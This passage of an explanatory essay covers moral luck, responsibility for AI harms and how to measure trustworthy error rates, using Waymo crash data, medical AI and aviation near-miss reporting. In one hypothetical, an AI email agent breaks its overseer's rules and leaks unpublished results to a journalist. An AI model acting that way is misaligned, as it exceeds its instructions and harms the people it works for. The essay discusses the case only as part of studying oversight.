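| How wrong the action was | 89% | 89% |
| How blameworthy the person was | 87% | 83% |
| How permissible the action was | 96% | 90% |
| How much punishment the person deserved | 64% | 55% |

Both toymakers took too little care, but only John made a faulty product, so they differ in error as well as harm. Most participants therefore based blame on care alone and ignored both differences.

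In another experiment, Kneer and Machery asked 89 people directly whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth. Again 87% agreed, although only 60% agreed completely. About half thought the two mothers deserved the same punishment. People gave similar answers to an abstract question about two people who do the same thing with different results.

Participants who read only one ending judged the unlucky person more harshly, as in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments. Kneer and Machery attribute this mainly to hindsight bias. They conclude that there is no general puzzle about luck in results, because very few people hold the third claim on reflection. They don't consider the disagreement about punishment a puzzle either, because punishment can serve purposes other than giving people what they deserve.

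Kneer and Machery's results depend partly on wording. They asked how "blameworthy" people were, but they mention unpublished findings in which outcomes affected answers more when the questions asked about "blame". Nearly all the research they discuss involved Westerners.

A published reply accepts the results but argues that the puzzle remains. It distinguishes what people believe in theory from the commitments they show in practice, since someone can sincerely reject a prejudice and still act on it. Side-by-side comparisons show what people believe in theory, whereas Nagel was writing about practice. He expected people to accept the control principle when they thought about it, and observed that the old judgements return "as soon as the argument is over". Kneer and Machery themselves note that in daily life we rarely compare a case with how else it could have ended.

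The reply is right that the conflict between theory and practice remains. But Kneer and Machery's findings weaken Moore's argument from our reactions. If most people give up their harsher judgement of the unlucky person when they see both cases, that judgement is poor evidence that the person deserves more blame. Majority opinion cannot settle the matter, since most people could be wrong about what others deserve.

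### Developers and AI systems

The control principle applies only to beings that can deserve blame. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that today's autonomous systems are not moral agents, although future ones might conceivably be. If that is right, a driverless car that runs a red light deserves no blame, whether or not it hits someone. Nagel distinguishes between blaming a person and calling something bad, and a lack of control rules out only blame. So we can still judge a car that often misreads signals to be a bad car, even if it could not have done better.

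This makes the system easier to assess than its developer. A regulator that takes a faulty car off the road is not punishing it, so the regulator cannot treat the car unfairly compared with an identical car that was luckier. The decision should depend on how much harm the car is likely to cause in future. A past crash counts only as evidence of that risk, so the identical car should come off the road too.

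The people behind the system can deserve blame, but they often cannot foresee or control exactly what it does. This may create a responsibility gap, which *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us assign and how much we strongly feel someone should bear.

In *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Demirtas argues that the responsibility gap is real. The argument starts by denying resultant moral luck, so the consequences of our actions do not affect our responsibility. Since what an AI system does is at most a consequence of what its makers and users did, Demirtas concludes that nobody is responsible for it. Demirtas goes further than Zimmerman, who allows that a person can be responsible for a death as long as this does not increase how much they are to blame. The hosts of the interview *Responsibility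 for Consequences and the AI Responsibility Gap with Huzeyfe Demirtas* mention a paper in which Demirtas argues against Zimmerman's kind of answer.

Demirtas does not find the gap worrying, because older technologies raise the same concern and the gap does not prevent us from justly punishing people, holding them accountable or expecting them to make amends. A company could therefore owe a victim amends even if nobody there is responsible for what the system did. Demirtas's argument also leaves the company's managers responsible for their own conduct, such as skipping a test.

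Porter reaches a different conclusion by looking at the decision to hand a task to the system. In Porter's view, harm from the system is attributable to the people who took part in that decision, including those who designed and approved the system and those who chose to use it. Attribution alone does not make them blameworthy, but they are if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk to others. A company that measured a risk accurately could still deserve blame for imposing it on people for a trivial benefit. Both grounds for blame exist when the system goes into use, so a reviewer can look for them before anyone is hurt.

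In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener proposes a form of responsibility, called strict moral answerability, that applies even when a harm results from blameless bad luck. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they fully met that obligation. Kiener's main example is Williams's lorry driver. The parents of the child he killed can ask him to explain what happened, show that he took care and acknowledge his part in the death. He owes them an answer even if he can say little more than that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control.

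Kiener's argument adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promised to take your children to the beach and could not, you still have a reason to go, and you should do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow. Similarly, a driver who tried to avoid a collision and failed still has reason to show the victim's family the respect that his precautions were meant to express. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. But David Shoemaker, for one, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which this accident does not.

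Answerability is much weaker than blame. It also differs from strict liability, because evidence of proper care can clear an answerable person of blame. If an autonomous lorry hits someone, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed and had duties to prevent such harm. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few, and that the difficulty is dealing with them all in practice. A victim's family might get a brief assurance of proper care from each of them and still not learn what went wrong.

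Kiener's condition requires harm, so it does not give anyone the right to demand an explanation when a car runs a red light at an empty junction, but it leaves room for other grounds. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of supervising AI agents that would also examine such cases. In its example, a research-group leader has an AI agent that handles dozens of emails an hour, far too many for her to check individually. Before the agent starts work, she sets out rules, values and the conditions under which it should ask her. She then inspects its logs and improves the instructions. If the agent causes harm, she is answerable regardless of fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

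Baum and colleagues recognise moral luck as an objection to this arrangement. Suppose two group leaders give their agents the same incomplete instructions. One agent reveals unpublished results when a journalist asks it a question, while the other is never asked. Only the first leader has to answer for a leak. This is easier to defend than blaming her more, since she has to explain herself because of bad luck, not because she was more careless. It would be harder to defend if her employer treated having to explain as a mark against her.

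Regular inspection also gives the luckier leader a chance to find the same fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A leader might forget to say that results are confidential, the software might turn her rule into the wrong constraint, the agent might break the rule, or she might neglect to read the logs. Any of these can happen without a leak, and different people need to correct them.

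## How to measure an error rate that can be trusted

To judge a system by its error rate, evaluators have to decide what counts as an error and count the uses in which one could have occurred. They also have to find the errors, including those nobody reported, estimate how much chance could have distorted the count, and give dangerous errors more weight than trivial ones. A mistake at any of these steps can make a bad system look good. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes unusually detailed safety data, which show what careful counting can and cannot establish.

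### Deciding what counts as an error

Rismani and colleagues borrow several linked ideas from safety engineering. An evaluator first chooses an attribute, meaning something observable about the system, such as how far from the kerb a car stops. A criterion then sets the safe range, which the evaluator needs in order to decide which measurements count as errors. If the attribute falls outside that range, the system may be in a hazardous state, which can lead to harm.

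Deciding what counts as an error takes judgement. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a driverless car that took a wrong route onto US 101 in October 2025. It was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it without a crash. Then an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. The episode counts as one crash, and would have counted as none if the SUV had come a little later, but it counts as an error either way.

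Few people would dispute that error, but other stops are harder to classify. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was legal, or whether a taxi would have stopped there. Taxis often stop illegally, so the two standards would give different error rates for the same driving.

An error rate need not be as subjective as a verdict on an accident, because people can choose the standard before they see the results, publish it and check whether others apply it in the same way. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did much of this for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. They wanted to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but driverless-car companies had to report almost any physical contact, while human drivers tend to report only more serious crashes. They therefore read the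 companies' accounts and, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company names, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police.

They began with 1,692 records covering 977 separate incidents. Removing cases such as those on private property or with a human driving left 736, of which 22% passed their test or might have. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they settled the rest by discussion. By this definition, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Other people might get a somewhat different figure, but they can see which question to ask about each case.

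Even a crash rate doesn't measure how often a system makes errors. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24 someone hit it from a different direction. Most of these crashes involved no obvious error by the Waymo. A crash count also leaves out every time a Waymo passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's published figures are rates of harm, or of events close to harm. They are still much more informative than a list of accidents because they come with the miles driven.

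### Choosing the exposure

Exposure should be measured by the number of opportunities for the error. If the error is passing a stopped school bus, exposure is the number of stopped school buses the car encounters. Errors per mile would fall during the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run, even if the software stayed the same.

The two rates in a comparison also need the same unit. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each car has crashed once in its own 100 miles. A company counts the crashes of its own cars, so its rate is calculated the second way. Comparing it with a rate calculated the first way would make an average driver look twice as dangerous as average. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

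A more serious objection is that companies can game an error rate by choosing where their systems are used. Suppose a car makes 100 errors in a million city miles, and its maker then adds nine million motorway miles with ten errors. The overall rate falls from 100 to 11 errors per million miles, although the car drives no better in the city. The remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each setting and combine them in fixed proportions that the company does not choose. If a regulator gives city and motorway driving equal weight, the combined rate is about 51 per million, however many motorway miles the company adds.

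Waymo leaves freeways out of its human benchmark. It also adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. Such choices can greatly affect the results. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the IIHS researchers found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo reports the opposite order, with 71% fewer injury crashes in Phoenix and 90% fewer in San Francisco. The figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but the adjustment may explain part of the gap, since the IIHS researchers used human crash rates for whole urban areas. Waymo's adjustment seems reasonable, and the company publishes the data others need to check it.

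Most of Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, and the US has no national requirement to report it, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo. A company that doesn't publish its mileage can't game its rate, but nobody can use a rate to hold the company accountable either.

Even an honestly reported error rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's figures come from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) cites an analysis of 130 medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, 93 of which had not been assessed at more than one site. A device's error rate at one hospital may be a poor guide to its rate at another with different patients and scanners.

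### Finding the errors nobody reported

A lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth shows what can go wrong when people count only the errors that someone complained about. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because more than 90% of denials patients appeal are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

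Suppose there were 100,000 denials, 200 appeals and 180 reversals. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 180 denials, or 0.18%, were wrong. The 99,800 denials that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 90% reversal rate among appeals may be far higher than the error rate among all denials, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But many of these patients are old and ill, and some will have given up on claims they would have won. A reversal may also rest on medical records that the insurer did not have at first, and whether the original denial was then an error depends on the standard used to judge it.

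The solution is to check a random sample of the denials nobody appealed. Doctors could review 400 of them without knowing what the tool had predicted or what later happened to the patients, which would also protect the doctors from outcome bias. If they judged 80 of the denials wrong, the error rate among unappealed denials would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points. They should also sample approvals, since a tool could avoid all wrongful denials by approving every claim.

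Reviewers miss errors too, but two of them can estimate how many. Suppose they check the same logs separately. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so the 30 errors on the second list are probably about half of all errors, which puts the total at about 60. Together they found 50, so they missed about 10. If some errors are hard for anyone to spot, the true total is higher.

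A comparison is unfair if people search harder for one side's errors. Waymo's cars record even light contact, whereas US drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises its benchmark for human drivers to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, rather than 82%.

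### What a clean record can prove

A system that has made no errors in testing may still have an error rate well above zero. If it errs with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent, its chance of getting through *n* uses without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. This is the *rule of three*:

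95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* uses without an error ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 uses without an error, for example, an evaluator can rule out rates above about 1% but not a rate of 0.5%.

The rule helps interpret Waymo's city figures. Waymo lists 100% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three areas because it had no such crashes there, but that figure is based on far more miles in some of these areas than in others.

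| Area | Driverless miles | Upper limit, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars are clearly safer than the benchmark on this measure. In Atlanta they may well be, but human drivers would also have about a 15% chance of covering 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. Austin is borderline, because a stricter, two-sided 95% interval replaces the 3 with about 3.7, which would put Austin's limit slightly above the benchmark.

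In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They started from the equation *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, where *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, *n* is the number of miles and *C* is the level of confidence, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*). Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a single death.

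In "Driving to Safety", Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show, before release, that the cars were safe enough. They also noted that safer cars are harder to assess because there are fewer failures to count.

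At the time, the Google project that became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated. But most of those miles came from a commercial service, so the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release it.

Waymo's cars were also involved in fatal crashes during those miles. According to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability, an empty Waymo was involved in one in San Francisco in January 2025. Boing Boing (2025) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, which the company says was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and drove away.

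With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3. This puts the upper limit for Waymo at about 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. To bring that limit below the benchmark, Waymo would have to drive a total of about 580 million miles without a third fatal crash. At the human rate, the distance it has driven so far would lead to about three deaths on average, so two is unsurprising whether its cars are somewhat safer than people or no safer. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

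This comparison is rough. The benchmark counts deaths on all kinds of road, while the Waymo figure counts fatal crashes involving one of its cars, whoever caused them. Another such crash happened in August 2026, when a human driver in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). With so few deaths, one or two crashes like this can determine the result, although they are very weak evidence of how well the software drives.

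The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, makes this point in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, which is sensible for measuring the service's overall effect. But an update can introduce a fault that 200 million earlier miles could not have revealed, so a regulator assessing a new version should give the older miles less weight.

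### Measuring something more frequent

When the worst outcome is too rare to compare, evaluators can count a related event that happens more often. For example, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, while the benchmark predicts more than 1,000. That difference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows the same contrast between frequent and rare events. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening by radiologists who used AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI found 338 cancers and standard screening found 262. The groups were almost equal in size, and a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance.

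The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or about 12% fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a substantial reduction to a modest increase, in large part because there were so few cases. If interval cancers had differed by the same proportion as cancers found at screening, the counts would have been roughly 77 and 98, and that difference would not have been significant either.

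The frequent measure also has a weakness, because some cancers found at screening would never have made the woman ill. Finding more of those helps nobody, but it would still raise the trial's figure for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Interval cancers are closer to the harm that screening is meant to prevent. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers, but weaker evidence that it spares women from harm.

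Similarly, Waymo's low injury rate would reliably indicate its death rate only if its injury crashes were about as deadly as human drivers'. They may be less deadly. Waymo lists 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, almost half of its total, and only 15 between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. That is encouraging, but it means that nobody can estimate Waymo's death rate simply by applying the human ratio of deaths to injuries.

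### When copies fail together

The rule of three treats each use as an independent trial, but copies of the same software share its faults. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that Waymo cars were recalled after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In an extreme case in April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, China, including on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that this seems to have caused several crashes.

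The lack of independence between repeated trials is a serious objection to naive error rates, but evaluators can allow for it. Suppose a car drives through 100 junctions 100 times each and makes no errors. If all 10,000 passes were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate would be about 0.03%. If the result depended entirely on the junction, so that the car either always or never misread a given signal, the test would amount to only 100 trials, and the limit would be about 3%.

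Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians use the following formula, in which *m* is the number of uses in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical:

effective number of uses = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 10,000 passes provide about as much information as 920 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 0.33%. The evaluator cannot estimate *ρ* from a test with no errors, and so has to estimate it from other tests or show results for several values. Testing 1,000 junctions ten times each is usually better than testing 100 junctions 100 times each.

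Shared faults also change the harm that errors cause. Suppose each of 4,000 robotaxis has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any day. If they fail independently, about four will need towing each day. If they all fail together on one day in 1,000, the average error rate is the same, but on that day 4,000 cars block the streets and ambulances cannot get through. Evaluators should therefore treat a fleet-wide failure as a separate kind of error, with its own probability and severity.

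Identical copies have one advantage. A harmless error in one car is evidence about every car with the same software, and one correction can fix them all. A human driver's lapse is seldom such good evidence about other drivers.

### Weighting errors by severity

To compare systems whose errors differ in severity, an evaluator needs the expected harm per use:

expected harm per use = the sum, over every kind of error, of (error rate × probability of harm given that error × size of the harm)

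The example of the delivery cart and the lorry showed that the safer system can have the higher error rate. Two systems that do the same job with the same error rate can also differ greatly in expected harm. Suppose two AI tools draft doctors' notes, and each makes 100 errors in 10,000 notes. A clerical error, such as a misspelled address, has a one in 1,000 chance of causing harm equal to one day of illness. A wrong drug dose has a one in 20 chance of causing ten days of illness.

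| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical errors per 10,000 notes | 99 | 80 |
| Dose errors per 10,000 notes | 1 | 20 |
| Expected harm from clerical errors | 0.099 days | 0.08 days |
| Expected harm from dose errors | 0.5 days | 10 days |
| Total expected harm per 10,000 notes | about 0.6 days | about 10.1 days |

Tool B causes about 17 times as much harm, although both tools have an error rate of 1%.

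The probabilities in such a table are matters of fact, but the sizes of the harms are partly value judgements, especially when an evaluator compares harms as different as a broken leg and a leaked medical record. An evaluator can publish the weights and check whether different ones change the ranking. The ranking could hardly change here, because Tool B makes 19 more dose errors than Tool A and 19 fewer clerical errors, which makes it worse on any weights that treat a dose error as more harmful than a clerical one.

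Sorting errors into a few levels by severity is cruder but often sufficient. Waymo reports separate rates for crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious or fatal injury. A raw count would give minor and fatal crashes the same weight, even though in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

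Total expected harm also doesn't show who is harmed. Gupta and colleagues, discussing the harms of testing itself, warn that two procedures with the same expected harm may distribute it very differently. If Tool B's dose errors mostly affected patients whose accents it misheard, the average would understate the risk to those patients and overstate it for everyone else. Evaluators can calculate expected harm separately for each group, although estimates for smaller groups have wider margins of error.

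Severity weighting also makes the most important part of the estimate the hardest to measure. A single dose error accounts for more than 80% of Tool A's expected harm. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of its notes would find about ten errors but have roughly a 90% chance of finding no dose error.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Engineers can study rare crashes by starting from near collisions, which are much more common. They recreate a recorded near collision in a simulator and vary details such as the other car's speed or the moment a pedestrian steps out. They then run the driving software in each version and give more weight to versions that occur more often on real roads.

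Suppose a car has a near collision every 50,000 miles, and the software crashes in one in 2,000 weighted replays. The estimated crash rate is then one per 100 million miles. Twenty thousand replays would produce about ten simulated crashes, whereas a fleet would have to drive about a billion miles to have ten real ones.

Waymo has also replayed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo says that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The method partly guarantees the first result, since replacing a speeding or drunk driver removes the speeding or drunkenness that started the crash. The second result is more informative, but human crashes don't include the mistakes that only a driverless car would make, like stopping in a freeway lane because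 it is not qualified to continue.

The accuracy of replays also depends on how realistically the simulated people behave. Engineers can test this by using the simulator to predict something they can measure, such as the rate of minor collisions. If the prediction is badly wrong, they have little reason to trust the simulator's predictions about fatal collisions.

Similarly, a language model may give no dangerous answers in a test of 1,000 prompts and still give some once people have sent it a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, even if the probability is tiny, instead of only recording whether it produced one. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts, and extend the trend to the much larger number that the model will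 receive in use.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in prompts. The exponent would then be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, which means the most dangerous prompt would have about a one in 460 chance in the first case and a one in 60 chance in the second. An evaluator could therefore predict harmful answers without having seen one. In a real test, the evaluator would fit the trend to several of the highest probabilities, because one extreme prompt could easily skew it.

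Jones, Tong and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, and could forecast across up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. But the forecast assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Someone who deliberately searches for a dangerous prompt will find one much sooner than ordinary users would, so a developer needs a separate estimate for attackers. The developer can also keep checking the forecast for ordinary users against samples of real prompts, and revise it if the worst of them are more dangerous than predicted.

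## How incident reviews treat failures that did no harm

An error rate shows how often a system fails, but someone still has to find out why. That is the purpose of an incident review, which usually has five steps:

1. **Detection.** Someone reports an event, or a log flags it.
2. **Selection.** The organisation decides whether to look into it.
3. **Investigation.** Reviewers establish what happened and why.
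4. **Judgement.** They rate the conduct of the people involved.
5. **Correction.** The organisation changes something and checks whether the change worked.

Knowing the outcome can distort the middle three steps. When somebody was hurt, reviewers are more likely to open a case, tend to investigate it more thoroughly, and may rate the same conduct more harshly, as the anaesthetists in Caplan's study did. Distorted selection does the most lasting damage because even a fair investigator can't learn from a case that was never opened.

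### Warnings before two crashes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

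Fifty years later, on January 29, 2025, another crash near Washington killed 67 people when an army helicopter and an airliner collided close to Reagan National Airport. A database already contained warnings of the danger. Michigan Public (2025) reports that, after the crash, investigators reviewed 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 and found 15,214 events in which an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

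FlightGlobal quotes Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have used at any time. According to Gizmodo, officials had reviewed near-collisions case by case, and each had ended safely. The cases were more alarming together, because the helicopter route ran directly beneath a path that airliners used for landing.

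None of the 85 closest encounters ended in a collision, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3.5% per encounter. With about two encounters a month, a 3.5% rate would mean a collision every 13 months. Investigators counted the encounters only after the crash, so hindsight may make the warning look clearer than it was, but this calculation uses only figures from before the crash.

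Past success may also have affected the controller on duty. The helicopter crew had said they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it. Investigators argue that this arrangement had worked so often that controllers found it harder to notice when it was failing (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge someone who avoids failure by luck. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or avoided failure only by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both higher than the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its managers this way will not correct those who avoid failure by luck.

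In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one, everyone saw data on past failures, but only some also read about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley found that information about near misses led people to take the riskier option. These people felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

Surviving a danger can be a good reason to lower an estimate of the risk, but usually only slightly. In the earlier flood example, one flood raised a reader's estimate of the yearly risk from 15% to about 22%, but one dry year should lower it only to about 14%. A reader who already knows the true risk should not lower their estimate at all.

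The effect also seems to occur outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An incident report should therefore describe what nearly happened. "The car ran a red light two seconds before a cyclist crossed" is a better summary than "no collision occurred".

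*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after near misses without a clear warning of danger. The study is observational, so other differences between these events could explain part of the result.

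Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes an accident at Burbank, California, in March 2000. A Southwest Airlines jet landed steeply and fast, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. The same kind of approach had worked repeatedly before. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, in which a risky practice becomes routine because nothing has gone wrong yet.

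Reviewers also need to adjust near-miss counts for exposure. During one month, monitoring equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 situations in which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground, while Memphis had five. But Atlanta had 253,360 interactions between aircraft and Memphis only 16,433, so the rate at Memphis was more than three times as high. Madsen and colleagues ask whether a high rate indicates danger or skill at handling aircraft close together. Reviewers can't tell from a count, but they can examine individual cases to find out whether the crews had planned to pass so close.

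### Confidential reporting in aviation

After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a programme for reporting mistakes and hazards and asked NASA to run it because NASA does not regulate airlines. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has taken reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others since April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter and send an alert to whoever can correct the hazard. After one such alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

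Reporters also get limited protection from punishment. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
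- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The exclusion of accidents means outcomes still count. Suppose two pilots make the same honest mistake on a runway. One just misses another aircraft, while the other hits one and seriously injures several passengers. The first pilot can report in confidence and avoid a penalty. If the second pilot files a report, NASA sends it to investigators and the FAA with the pilot's name attached. This rule is easier to defend as a way of getting information than as a judgment of what the pilots deserve, because investigators will hear about the collision anyway but may never learn of the near miss unless the pilot reports it.

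By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. This is good evidence that people will report their mistakes if they feel safe doing so, but weaker evidence that the system prevents accidents. NASA calls the number prevented "unknowable". The reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people choose whether to send them and, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, staff do not verify them. Monthly reports have grown from about 400 in the early years to more than 10,000, but that may mostly reflect more flying and a greater willingness to report.

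The reporting system has also proved hard to copy. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a similar system for US railways, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Discipline that ignores the result

Many hospitals have adopted *just culture*, an approach in which an employer responds to the quality of an employee's choice, regardless of how much harm followed. *Gap Assessment of Hospitals' Adoption of the Just Culture Principles* (Barger, Marella and Charney, 2011) describes the approach's three categories of behaviour.

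| Behaviour | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A slip, lapse or mistake | Console the employee and examine the system |
| At-risk behaviour | Taking a risk without recognising it, or wrongly believing it is justified | Coach the employee and examine the incentives |
| Reckless behaviour | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Discipline the employee |

Suppose two nurses skip a barcode check because the scanner is slow and everyone else skips it too, but only one of them gives the wrong drug. Both need coaching, and the hospital needs a faster scanner. A manager who disciplines only that nurse shows what Barger and colleagues call severity bias.

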